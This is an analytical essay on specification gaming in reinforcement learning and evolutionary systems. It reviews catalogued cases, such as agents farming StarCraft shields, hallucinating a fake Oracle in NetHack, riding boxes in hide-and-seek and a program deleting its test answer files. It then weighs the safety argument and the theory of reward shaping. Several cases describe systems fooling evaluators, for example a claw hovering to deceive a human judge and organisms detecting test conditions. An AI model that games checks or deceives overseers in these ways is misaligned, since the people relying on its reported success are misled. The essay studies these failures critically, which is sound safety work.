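Rewards for walking usually measure speed but not how the body moves, and they can also fail to get it moving at all. In a competition to control a simulated skeleton with an artificial leg, the organisers' reward included only a very small penalty for not moving, and one team's agents stood still. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019), which collects the entrants' solutions, the team multiplied the penalty by eight and capped it at 12, so that standing still earned a slightly negative reward while walking at the right speed still earned 10.

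The same team also added terms for bending the knees, facing the right way and not crossing the legs, and made them all penalties. In their trials with positive rewards, the agent had pursued the extra rewards for their own sake. A penalty can still change which policy is best, but an agent can't accumulate reward by repeating something that only loses it points.

Most simulated walkers also train under a rule, separate from the reward function, that ends the episode if the torso drops below a certain height. Dharna and colleagues explain that this saves computing time and makes learning easier. Without the rule, a robot that walks well for ten seconds and then falls will thrash on the ground for the rest of the episode, and the penalties for wasted energy will lower the value of its earlier good steps.

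Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed the rule from a humanoid walker. Their algorithm collected as many different gaits as it could, rather than only the fastest, and sorted them by the share of time each foot spent on the ground. They had assumed a share of zero was impossible, since a walker has to put its feet down. The humanoid fell over at once and learned to push itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and both feet off the ground almost the whole time. In an earlier evolutionary experiment, which Joel Lehman and colleagues included in their 2020 collection of such stories, a six-legged robot had also moved quickly without using its feet, by flipping onto its back.

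Batra and colleagues removed the height limit on purpose, so for them the hip-sliding was a discovery. For someone who wanted a walking robot, it would have been a failure, and restoring the limit would have fixed it without any change to the reward. The limit had required the robot to stay upright, which the reward did not. In Road Runner and Q*bert, too, a rule about when an episode ends determined whether a loophole was worth exploiting. Copying a reward function into a new simulator without copying these rules changes the task.

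The humanoid could slide on its hips even in a perfect simulator. Fixing the simulator would have stopped two other exploits. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated walker that exploited a bug to hook its legs together and slide along the ground, and the hide-and-seek agents rode on top of boxes.

Designers can write the desired posture into the reward instead of using a rule about falling. *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for a bicycle robot with a movable head, using a long table of hand-written terms. The term with the largest weight for staying upright, 5, applies only when the wheels are pressing on the ground and the head is not. The robot also has to learn to balance upside down, and a separate set of terms for that task rewards the posture that counts as a fall in the upright task.

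## Cases in which a minimal reward was exploited

The circling bicycle and the flipped brick both exploited terms that a minimal reward would not have contained. But agents have also exploited rewards given only for winning a battle, finding a character or staying out of sight, so a designer who could get an agent to learn from the final result alone would still have to worry about loopholes.

### Reward faults and environment faults

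Dharna and colleagues distinguish reward faults from environment faults largely by what needs to be fixed. A designer generally corrects a reward fault by changing what is rewarded, and an environment fault by fixing a bug or adding a missing rule. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) had already made much the same distinction between "misspecified fitness functions" and "unintended debugging".

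Dharna and colleagues call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy", because the reward and the constraints of the environment together define the task. A designer can often close the same loophole by changing either the reward or the constraints.

Even a minimal reward needs code that checks whether the agent has achieved the result, and a designer can get that code wrong, as with the stacked bricks.

### Two rewards for the same battles

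The closest thing to a paired comparison comes from the strategy game StarCraft II. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) presents a set of small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit on one side and sees only what is near that unit. The game's built-in AI, which follows hand-written rules, controls the other side. A battle ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and a timeout counts as a defeat for the agents. The researchers measure success by the share of battles won and offer two reward functions. The default one rewards damage to the enemy, each enemy killed and winning. The sparse one gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

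In the game, units of the Protoss race have shields that absorb damage first and recharge after a while without being hit. According to Dharna and colleagues, the dense reward counted damage to shields as well as to the units themselves. Samvelyan told them that agents passed up chances to finish off Protoss units, let the shields recharge and then shot the shields down again.

The bonus for winning doesn't rule this out, since agents can farm the shields first and win later, losing only time. In an invented example, finishing the battle is worth 300 points, and waiting for the shields to recharge adds another 50. With a discount factor of 0.99, which Samvelyan and colleagues used in training, waiting 10 steps lowers the value of finishing by about 29 points and adds about 45 from the shields, so waiting is worthwhile. Waiting 20 steps lowers it by about 55 and adds about 41, so waiting is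 not worthwhile. Whether the loophole is worth using therefore depends on how fast shields recharge, which a reader can't learn from the reward function.

Jakob Foerster, who also worked on the benchmark, recalls a different exploit from "the first experiments" without reward shaping, presumably with the reward of +1 or −1. The rewards were rising, and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to move their units outside the area where they could control them. The game's built-in AI, which Foerster calls "pretty competent", then took back control of the units and did the fighting.

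The researchers changed the boundary logic so that the built-in AI could no longer take over. Dharna and colleagues remark that if the researchers had instead penalised the agents for each takeover, the same behaviour would have counted as a reward fault.

It isn't clear which exploit came first. Dharna and colleagues write that the agents broke out of the area after a patch had stopped the shield exploit, though they don't describe the patch. Foerster places the breakout in the earliest experiments. The 2019 paper's sections on rewards and settings mention neither exploit, but they do describe a related precaution. StarCraft units normally return fire without orders, and Samvelyan and colleagues switched this off for the agents' units so that the agents would have to discover tactics themselves. They don't connect this change with units leaving the area.

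Under the minimal reward, which counts only wins, an agent gains nothing by letting shields recharge. Leaving the area would probably have raised its score under either reward, because a built-in AI that wins battles also damages and kills enemy units. The minimal reward therefore removed one loophole and left the other unchanged, so on this evidence it was the safer of the two.

The comparison is loose, however, because neither researcher specifies the battle, the learning algorithm or the number of runs, and we don't know whether agents trained on damage ever tried leaving the area. The dense reward may even have kept them in the fight, since an agent rewarded for every hit has a reason to learn to shoot long before it can win.

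### An Oracle that wasn't there

The NetHack score, which agents exploited by staying on the early levels, is a dense reward. A much sparser task in the same game gives a single reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character who appears below the fifth level of the dungeon. Agents trained on that reward alone made no progress. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) therefore added a dense reward derived from a language model's judgments about the game.

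NetHack describes events in short messages, such as "The door opens." The researchers gave the language model, Llama 2, half a million pairs of these messages and asked which message in each pair showed better play. They then trained a small network to predict the answers and used its score for each new message as the extra reward.

Two design choices were meant to keep this reward from dominating. The first divided the reward for a message by the cube of the number of times it had appeared in the episode, so an agent that triggered the same message forever would earn in total only about 1.2 times what it earned the first time. The second was to weight the rewards so that finding the Oracle added 500 to the return, while a message that scored one standard deviation above average added 0.1 on its first appearance. An agent would have needed 5,000 such first appearances to match one success.

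The agent reached a success rate of about 30 percent, averaged over ten training runs. (Dharna and colleagues give 40 percent.) No earlier method had made meaningful progress on the task without human demonstrations. But when Klissarov and colleagues examined the agent's play, they found that it almost never went past the first level.

The agent learned to survive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a hallucinogenic monster, which it killed and ate. To a hallucinating player, monsters look like other creatures, and their appearance keeps changing. The agent then found another monster and stayed near it without attacking, even if the monster attacked first. If the agent survived and the hallucination lasted long enough, the monster eventually looked like the Oracle. The success check tested only whether a nearby character looked like the Oracle, so the agent received its 50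 points.

The loophole was in the simple check, so the care taken over the dense reward made no difference. Klissarov and colleagues also tried a repaired version of the task, in which finding the Oracle counts only if the agent isn't hallucinating. Agents with the same two rewards still solved it, though less often.

The dense reward contributed to the exploit, since agents trained on the success reward alone never discovered the trick. It favoured fighting and exploring, and two of its most highly rated messages were offers of a corpse to eat, which may have helped lead the agent to the mold. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards which each lead to acceptable behaviour can lead to bad behaviour when combined. That description slightly understates the flaw in the success reward, which caused no trouble alone because the agent was too weak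 to earn it by any route. A better learning algorithm might have found the same loophole without the dense reward.

Whether the agent exploited the faulty check also depended heavily on chance. When the researchers reworded their instructions to the language model, keeping nearly the same meaning, the resulting agent learned to go down the dungeon and find the real Oracle, even though the faulty check was still in place. A team that started with that wording might never have discovered that the check was broken.

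### Measuring only the result

The success check is harder to write when the result is a matter of degree. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump as high as possible. His first score was the greatest height reached by a creature's centre of gravity, with no terms for legs, crouching or pushing off. Most of the creatures were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but some scored highly by being tall towers that didn't move.

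Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, so a tower that stood still would now score nothing. Some of the new creatures scored almost ten times better than before, but they weren't jumping either. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung high into the air as the body turned over.

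Both scores were about as simple as a score for jumping can be, and both measured only the result, not the method. Krcah's correction changed the definition of height but added no guidance about how to jump, and it too had a loophole. The whole body was supposed to leave the ground, but neither score required this.

The same collection includes GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. In one evaluation, the tests for a sorting program checked only that the numbers in its output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One evolved program deleted the files, and the tests then gave every program a perfect score. This exploit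 depended on the environment as well as the tests, since programs under test had permission to delete the answers. Pass-or-fail rewards for language models that write code rely on the same kind of test.

### Hide-and-seek

Success is easier to define in hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), two teams play the game in a simulated space with movable boxes, ramps and walls. On each step of play, the hiders receive a reward of +1 if all of them are hidden and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. For the first 96 of the 240 steps, the seekers can't move and nobody receives a reward, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

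Although this reward is frequent, it is close to minimal, because the agents get nothing for touching a box or building a shelter.

The reward had one other term, a penalty of 10 for going too far outside a play area 18 metres square. According to Dharna and colleagues, early versions of the space had no edges, and the hiders always won by picking up a wall and running away backwards, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers enclosed the space and added the penalty. Dharna and colleagues therefore say that this case could have gone in either of their groups. It also shows how a reward can stop being minimal, because the designers added a term in response to a gap in the environment.

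Further exploits came much later in training. The hiders learned to build shelters after about 25 million episodes, and about 75 million episodes later the seekers learned to climb in using ramps. The hiders soon moved the ramps to the edge of the area and locked them there. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million episodes in all, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let an agent move itself even when it wasn't touching the ground, and any box it held moved with it. If the researchers had stopped training after 200 million episodes, they would have seen no sign of this loophole.

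The researchers describe another exploit in a blog post that Dharna and colleagues quote. Hiders pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, and it passed through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

The agents that used these tricks did meet the success condition. The seekers riding boxes saw the hiders, and the hiders who got rid of a ramp stayed hidden. Whether the tricks count as failures depends on what the designers wanted besides winning. Baker and colleagues list box riding as one of six stages in the agents' growing skill, and later in the same paper give it as an example of "unwanted behaviors" that better environments should prevent.

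The hiders learned to lock every box before the seekers could move, which stopped the riding without any change to the simulator. But a team of one or two hiders often didn't have time to lock all the boxes, so the hiders' average reward kept falling even after they had found the defence.

In one variant of the game, the seekers earned 3 points for each piece of food they collected, and the hiders lost the same amount. The researchers hoped that the hiders would build a large fort around the food, but the hiders instead used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with long boxes. A penalty for being too close to the outer wall delayed this strategy but didn't prevent it. In the main version, hiders lost a point for this only after preparation was over. Without the penalty, they learned the strategy with half as much training. When the penalty applied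 throughout the episode, they needed twice as much training as in the main version, and they learned to stand back and push the seekers with a long box. A rule that kept hiders away from seekers during preparation would have been a more direct fix.

### Winning because the opponent crashed

A reward for winning a board game seems to leave little to exploit. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 competition in which a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. Most students entered conventional search programs, but one entry was a neural network trained by an evolutionary algorithm. Its way of encoding moves let it select squares extremely far from the centre.

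The evolved player learned to move immediately to a very distant square. The other programs enlarged their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the match. Storing every square of a board a million squares wide and a million high takes a trillion entries, far more than a classroom computer could hold in 1997.

Lehman and colleagues don't specify the score that guided evolution, but they report that the far-away move led to many wins. Counting a crash as a loss is a reasonable rule for a competition, so the wins were valid even though the player hadn't shown that it could play. A designer who wanted a good player could change the environment by limiting how far away a move may be, or by training against opponents that store only the occupied squares. The designer could also change the success check by refusing to count a crash as a win. None of these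 repairs involves an intermediate reward, because no intermediate reward caused the problem.

A minimal reward therefore removes some loopholes but not all of them. A reward for winning rules out tricks like recharging the shields and leaves the designer fewer terms to check. But the designer still has to define success correctly and find the gaps in the environment, and a capable agent may find those gaps first. These accounts don't show how often that happens, because nobody counted the projects in which an agent trained on a minimal reward without problems.

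## What a catalogue of cases can and cannot show about safety

Most of the cases described so far became widely known through collections of similar cases. Researchers use these collections to argue that specification gaming is a safety problem. The strength of that argument depends partly on how the compilers found and chose the cases.

### Three overlapping collections

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, posted a list of specification gaming examples in April 2018. She took the first 30 entries from earlier lists, and anyone can propose more through an online form. Krakovna and colleagues counted around 60 examples in April 2020. She puts the number at over 70 in AI Impacts' undated *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*.

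Krakovna accepts only examples of specification gaming, not solutions that are merely surprising, but she is less strict about how they are documented. A 2024 copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, cites research papers, YouTube videos and a software bug report. The source for one entry is a tweet from someone whose robot vacuum cleaner learned to drive backwards because it had no bumper sensors on its back.

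Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution. They received 90 submissions and published 32 first-hand accounts as a "greatest hits" collection. Two of their four categories cover gaming, and the other two cover results that exceeded the researchers' hopes and results that resemble something in nature.

Dharna and colleagues published their 26 accounts in August 2026. Ten come from the public record, and the researchers involved supplied the other 16. The compilers called for stories on social media and also approached people who had already told them a suitable one, for example "over drinks at a conference". They asked for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, especially if the behaviour could seem unsafe. They left out nearly all staged tests, in which researchers build a scenario to see whether a model will deceive or blackmail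 someone. Twelve of the 26 accounts are in the chapter on reward hacking, and some of the others describe successes such as AlphaGo's play.

Adding these numbers together would count some cases more than once. At least a dozen entries on Krakovna's list come from Lehman and colleagues, and the boat race, the hide-and-seek agents and the evolved radio are in both her list and the 2026 collection. The catalogues also share compilers, since Krakovna, Lehman and Jeff Clune all co-wrote the 2026 paper.

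### What the cases establish

A single well-documented case is enough to show that a system can exploit a loophole in its objective, and the collections contain dozens. They also show that this happens outside games and reinforcement learning. For example, researchers trained CycleGAN, an image-translation system, to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back. It hid the details of each photograph in the map as a pattern too faint for people to see, then used the pattern to restore the photograph.

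Similar exploits recur under different training methods. In 1994 Karl Sims bred virtual creatures for speed, scoring them on how fast their centre of mass moved horizontally. They evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. More than twenty years later, David Ha let a reinforcement learning agent alter its own simulated body, and it grew extremely long legs and fell forward to reach its goal. Dharna and colleagues conclude from such pairs that reward hacking doesn't depend on a particular algorithm. The collections support that conclusion well, because it requires only that both cases happened.

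### Missing failures and missing successes

We can't estimate from the collections how often gaming happens, because nobody knows how many projects could have produced a case. If 70 cases came from 700 projects, one project in ten had a problem, but if they came from 70,000, it was one in a thousand. Dharna and colleagues nevertheless call unexpected behaviour "commonplace" in modern AI and write that most experienced developers have learned to expect loopholes in most reward functions. Their view is informed and deserves some weight, but it isn't based on a count.

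People tend to select and retell cases of gaming that make good stories, such as the burning boat going round in circles. An agent that games its reward in a dull way probably goes unreported. Lehman and colleagues say that researchers often treat such behaviour as an obstacle, fix the bug and move on without publishing it. Gaming that nobody notices can't appear in a catalogue at all. The StarCraft researchers thought their agents were learning to fight until they watched the battles, and they would have had no case to submit if they hadn't watched.

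The collections miss cases of gaming that nobody noticed or reported, but they also leave out successful projects, which makes gaming look more typical than it is. We therefore can't tell whether, on balance, they overstate or understate how common gaming is.

For the same reason, counting cases cannot show whether minimal rewards are harder to exploit than dense ones. Agents often learn nothing from a minimal reward, so designers tend to use dense ones. If nine projects in ten used dense rewards, and both kinds were equally easy to exploit, about nine cases in ten would involve a dense reward.

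*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) criticises a similar reliance on anecdote in research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people didn't intend. It compares this research with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. Researchers then noted the most impressive signs, such as when a chimpanzee saw a swan and signed "water bird", without asking how often something similar would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim.

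The criticism from Summerfield and colleagues applies only partly to specification gaming, which they accept is documented in a large literature. A reader can compare the boat's score with its route without guessing at a motive. But the collections of cases lack a baseline, as the early ape studies did. Cases involving language models are also harder to interpret. According to AI Impacts, Krakovna thinks it takes a judgement call to tell whether such a model is gaming its objective or failing for lack of ability.

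The growth of a list does not reliably show whether specification gaming is becoming more common. A note under *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a forum post about Krakovna's list, attributes a batch of new submissions to recent attention. The list doubled in its first two years and grew much more slowly after that, but the slowdown does not show that gaming became rarer. The collections also do not measure harm. Most of the agents acted in games or simulators, where a typical consequence was a wasted experiment.

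### Errors in retelling

Lehman and colleagues warn that stories passed on by word of mouth are prone to error, but written versions contain errors too. In Krakovna's list, for example, the bicycle agent circles its goal, when it actually circled its starting point. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 65* presents the boat race as a case in which OpenAI allegedly "developed and deployed an AI system, which harmed OpenAI", and an automatic classification on the same page dates the problem to after deployment. But OpenAI had run an experiment on a video game and published the result itself.

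The errors about the source of the boat's points and about the flipped brick matter more, because they make a different kind of reward appear to be at fault. Compilers can also record their doubts. Krakovna, for example, notes in the entry on the reappearing key in Montezuma's Revenge that the game's developers may have intended the key to reappear.

### The safety argument, step by step

Both Krakovna and colleagues and Dharna and colleagues argue from these cases to a wider concern about safety. Neither group sets out the argument as a list, but it has roughly these steps:

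1. The objective used in training is nearly always a proxy for what the designer wants.
2. Training searches for behaviour that earns a high reward, whether or not the designer intended that behaviour.
3. Stronger optimisers, which search better or for longer, find more loopholes.
4. Gaming can do more harm outside games and simulators.
5. Designers therefore have to get better at specifying tasks as agents become more capable.

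The cases most strongly support the claim that training optimises for reward rather than for intended behaviour. The claim would be plausible without them, since a learning algorithm receives a numerical reward and no information about what the designer meant, but the cases confirm it for several kinds of algorithm.

The catalogued cases give less support to the claim that objectives are nearly always proxies. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) offers a general reason to believe it. People's reward functions often express both a goal and their beliefs about how to reach it, as when a designer rewards a soccer robot for touching the ball.

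Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected return on the proxy can never lower the expected return on the true objective. The CoastRunners score fails this test, because a boat that switches from finishing the race to circling in the lagoon gains points and loses the race. One such example proves that a particular proxy is hackable, but establishing whether most proxies are hackable requires a mathematical argument, however many examples a catalogue contains.

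The evidence that stronger optimisers find more loopholes is mixed. The hide-and-seek agents learned to ride boxes only late in training, which fits the claim. But in Minecraft, the agent that already had better crafting habits was the one that avoided the phantom items. Comparing the cases doesn't help, because the task, the reward and the algorithm all change at once. To test the claim, researchers have to vary the strength of the agent while keeping the task fixed.

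We can't judge from games how serious a reward loophole would be elsewhere. Dharna and colleagues ask readers to imagine the boat-racing agent driving real cars, or an agent applying a dangerous control strategy to a fusion reactor. These worries are reasonable but hypothetical, and evidence for them would have to come from systems that people use.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that other safeguards won't make up for a faulty objective. A company could limit what an agent can do, monitor it, or test it at length before relying on it. Dharna and colleagues answer that an agent can also learn to exploit its overseer during training. In their example, a simulated claw learned to hover between the camera and an object, so the person judging it thought it had grasped the object. They also doubt that better objectives alone will be enough, since any approximation of "safe"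 behaviour is itself a proxy. Krakovna and colleagues raise the possibility of designing agents that correct a designer's false assumptions instead of exploiting them.

### Objections to the cases

Krakovna and colleagues grant that, on benchmarks, gaming can be good from an algorithm designer's point of view. If an Atari game is used to test whether an algorithm can solve difficult tasks, they write, it is unimportant whether the agent used a loophole. But the same ingenuity, they add, becomes a problem when someone actually wants an agent to stack bricks.

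Their concession may be too generous, because researchers also use Atari scores to compare how well agents play, and the blinking-platform bug in Q*bert made such a comparison misleading. Even so, the objection doesn't conflict with the safety argument, which also assumes that the algorithm is working well.

Krakovna and colleagues argue that cases that depend on a simulator bug are still relevant to real systems. A real robot can't hook its legs together and slide along the floor as the simulated walker did, but the underlying fault is the designer's false assumption, and designers make false assumptions about the real world too. They give the example of a system for optimising traffic whose designers assume that the routing software has no bugs or security holes, when a sufficiently capable agent might discover one.

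The collections also contain some physical cases. The evolved radio picked up real signals, and the vacuum cleaner that drove backwards was a real machine, though the evidence for it, a tweet, is weak. Peter Vamplew reported in 2004 that a Lego robot, rewarded for staying on a track, avoided a curve by reversing along a straight section. It had no reverse action, so it moved backwards by alternating left and right turns. The objection is still correct about individual bugs, because a trick that depends on a flaw in one physics engine won't work anywhere else.

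A flawed simulator can also make an agent look more capable than it is. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the video game Doom. In some runs the agent found a way of moving that kept the monsters from ever shooting a fireball. The trick exploited errors in the imitation and did not work in the real game.

Researchers patched many of these exploits easily, but a patch may only lead to another exploit. Peter Whidden stopped his Pokémon agent from watching flowers by raising one threshold, and OpenAI dealt with the hovering claw by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Patching was harder in a 2001 experiment on Krakovna's list, which used digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. To keep them from evolving to copy themselves faster, a researcher tested each mutant in a separate environment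 and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to detect the test conditions and stop copying themselves there. When he randomised the test's inputs, they evolved to speed up only some of the time, and enough of them passed the test for the population to keep getting faster.

Even a patch that works comes after somebody has seen the failure. This does little harm in a game, where the agent can fail thousands of times before anyone relies on it. It could be a serious problem where a first failure does serious damage or is hard to see. Lehman and colleagues also warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after it has happened. A loophole that took one line of code to close may still have been hard to foresee.

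### Objections about what agents learn

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reinforcement learning agents generally do not try to maximise their reward, though people often say that they do. He reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward.

In one of Turner's examples, a person presses a reward button whenever an AI puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever in the network led to that action, such as recognising trash and picking it up. The AI might later work out that the button causes the strengthening. But training has never rewarded it for going after the button, so Turner sees no reason to expect it to do so.

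Training that selects agents for high reward need not produce agents that pursue reward. Turner points out that evolution selected animals for genetic fitness without making them aim at it. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal is the only red object in the environment, training favours an agent that seeks red objects as strongly as one that seeks reward.

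Turner later specified that his argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly to make well-rewarded actions more likely. He accepts that some algorithms provably find the policy with the highest return, but argues that the proofs require more exploration than a real-world agent could survive. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern Branwen's counter-argument that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that involves no unnecessary reasoning.

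Behaviour in training can't easily show which account of an AI's motives is right. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that the rival accounts have the same justification, which is that an AI with any of the proposed motives would behave in ways that training favours.

The collected cases remain valid whether or not trained agents want reward. The safety argument is that training searches for high reward, which it can do without producing an agent that wants reward. The boat circled because circling had earned points. Turner similarly argues in *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* that what people call reward hacking is almost always the discovery of an unintended solution, not the pursuit of the reward signal for its own sake. One commenter on the essay doubted that this distinction is natural. Turner also writes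 that he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already have the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins.

The dispute matters more for predicting what an agent will do in a new situation. An agent that wanted reward would have a reason to look for loopholes everywhere, including in the process that computes its reward, whereas an agent with habits formed by past rewards would be more likely to repeat the exploits that worked in training. Turner concludes that researchers should stop looking for an objective that is safe to maximise and ask what each reward will reinforce. Designers would still need to find loopholes, because a reward for collecting dirt can reinforce tipping it out and collecting it again.

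An agent trained with a correct reward can also pursue the wrong goal. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) call this goal misgeneralisation in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*. It happens when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that its designers didn't intend.

In their main example, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert visits the spheres correctly, and the agent learns that following the expert earns reward. The researchers then swap in an "anti-expert", whose route takes the spheres in an incorrect sequence. The agent keeps following it, even though it can observe that the reward is now negative. The reward function was correct throughout, but in training, following the expert earned the same reward as visiting the spheres in order. The result also fits Turner's view, since this agent was evidently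 not aiming at reward.

The same thing can happen without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten examples of evaluating an expression such as x + y − 3, each with two unknown values that the model had to ask for. When they gave it expressions with no unknowns, it still asked a question before answering, such as "What's 6?"

Krakovna considers the evidence for goal misgeneralisation weaker than the evidence for specification gaming, and according to AI Impacts she thinks it so far concerns only how systems behave. But the examples do show that a better reward function does not guarantee the intended behaviour. Even with a flawless minimal reward, a designer would still have to train the agent in situations where the intended goal earns a different reward from goals that resemble it.

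## When extra rewards change the best behaviour

A short calculation can show how large an extra reward has to be before a simple loop becomes a better policy than doing the task. A catalogue of cases can't show this, though it can show that agents sometimes loop for points and never do the task. The 1999 theorem behind potential-based shaping is more general because it holds however large the extra reward is.

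### When looping beats finishing

In an invented example, an agent can finish its task on step 50 for a reward of 100, which ends the episode. It can also go round a loop that takes 10 steps, brings it back to where it started and pays x points on the last step. Nothing stops it from looping for ever. With a discount factor of γ, finishing is worth

100γ⁴⁹

because the reward loses value on each of the 49 steps after the first. The laps are worth

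xγ⁹ + xγ¹⁹ + xγ²⁹ + … = xγ⁹ / (1 − γ¹⁰)

because each lap's reward counts for γ¹⁰ times as much as the one before. Looping is the better policy when the second quantity is larger than the first, that is, when

x > 100γ⁴⁰(1 − γ¹⁰)

At γ = 0.99, γ⁴⁰ is about 0.669 and 1 − γ¹⁰ is about 0.0956, so looping is the better strategy once a lap gives more than about 6.4 points. At γ = 0.999, the two factors are about 0.961 and 0.00996, and the threshold falls to about 0.96 points.

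| Discount factor | Value of finishing | Value of looping for ever | Looping wins when x exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.59x | 0.96 |
| 0.95 | 8.1 | 1.57x | 5.2 |
| 0.98 | 37.2 | 4.56x | 8.2 |
| 0.99 | 61.1 | 9.55x | 6.4 |
| 0.999 | 95.2 | 99.6x | 0.96 |

A designer might raise the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.999 to give a distant finish more weight. This increases the value of the finish by about half, but it multiplies the value of endless laps by ten. A smaller bonus is therefore enough to make endless laps the better choice, and the bonus needed approaches zero as γ approaches 1.

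This holds only for agents that are fairly patient. The threshold peaks at about 8.2 points, near γ = 0.98, and falls again at lower values of γ. At γ = 0.9, the finish is so distant that it is worth barely half a point at the start, so an agent will loop for less than a point per lap because the first lap ends sooner. Making an agent short-sighted therefore does not prevent loops if the real reward is far away.

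The same threshold applies to taking a single lap before finishing. If one lap is worth the delay, so is the next, because the agent returns to the same position and faces the same choice, so it never finishes. With a limit of 500 steps and no discounting, however, the agent has time for 45 laps before it must head for the finish. Any positive x then makes it worth delaying the finish until the last moment, but skipping the finish altogether is worthwhile only if a lap earns more than 20 points.

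### A reward for the change in potential

A designer can give an agent hints without creating such a loop by attaching a number to every state. This number is the state's potential, written Φ (phi), and it is higher in states that the designer considers more promising. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives this extra reward in addition to the original one. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potential to a landscape over the states. Ignoring the discount factor, the agent earns points for going uphill and loses them when it comes back down.

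In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding a reward of this form leaves the optimal policies unchanged, and that no other form guarantees this without knowledge of the environment. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that lacked this form, and showed how to build potentials from the distance to a goal or from a list of subgoals.

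The first half of the theorem has a short proof. Suppose an agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. After discounting, its extra rewards are:

- first step: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- second step: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- third step: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

What the agent gains for arriving in s₁ on the first step, it loses for leaving s₁ on the second, and the same happens with s₂. Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After n steps the total is

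γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as n grows, leaving −Φ(s₀). The agent's actions don't affect its starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, turn the resemblance to physics into a formal theory. In a conservative force field, the energy needed to move from one point to another is the same by every route. Likewise, potential-based shaping adds the same total reward to all routes of the same length between two states.

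### A cycle of three states

Suppose an agent can move from A to B, from B to C, and from C either to the goal, which ends the episode, or back to A. The discount factor is 0.99. One designer gives a bonus of 1 for each step towards the goal and nothing for going back, much like the reward that made the simulated bicycle ride in circles. Another designer sets each state's potential to minus the number of steps left to the goal, so the potential is −3 at A, −2 at B, −1 at C and 0 at the goal.

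| | Bonus for progress only | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | +1 | +1.02 |
| B to C | +1 | +1.01 |
| C to A | 0 | −1.97 |
| C to the goal | +1 | +1 |
| Straight to the goal, discounted total | 2.97 | 3 |
| Round the cycle for ever, discounted total | 67.0 | 3 |

With the one-sided bonus, circling earns 64 points more than going to the goal. The agent does better by circling unless the original reward for reaching the goal is more than about 65. With the potential-based reward, both policies earn exactly 3 extra points, so the original reward alone determines which policy is better.

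Circling can earn shaping reward, but no more than any other policy earns from the same start. People sometimes describe the theorem by saying that a cycle earns none, but Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this is too strong. In the example, one lap starting from A earns about 0.09. Even an agent that could stand still in A would earn 0.03 on every step, because γΦ(s) − Φ(s) is positive when the potential is negative. Over an endless episode, the rewards for standing still add up to 3, the same total as for circling.

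The γ in the formula is easy to leave out, but without it the guarantee fails if the agent discounts future rewards. The three steps round the cycle would then earn +1, +1 and −2, which sum to zero before discounting. Because the loss comes last, discounting shrinks it more than the gains. Each lap earns about 0.03, or about 1 point over an endless episode, while standing still earns nothing. An agent whose job was to wait in A would have a small incentive to circle instead.

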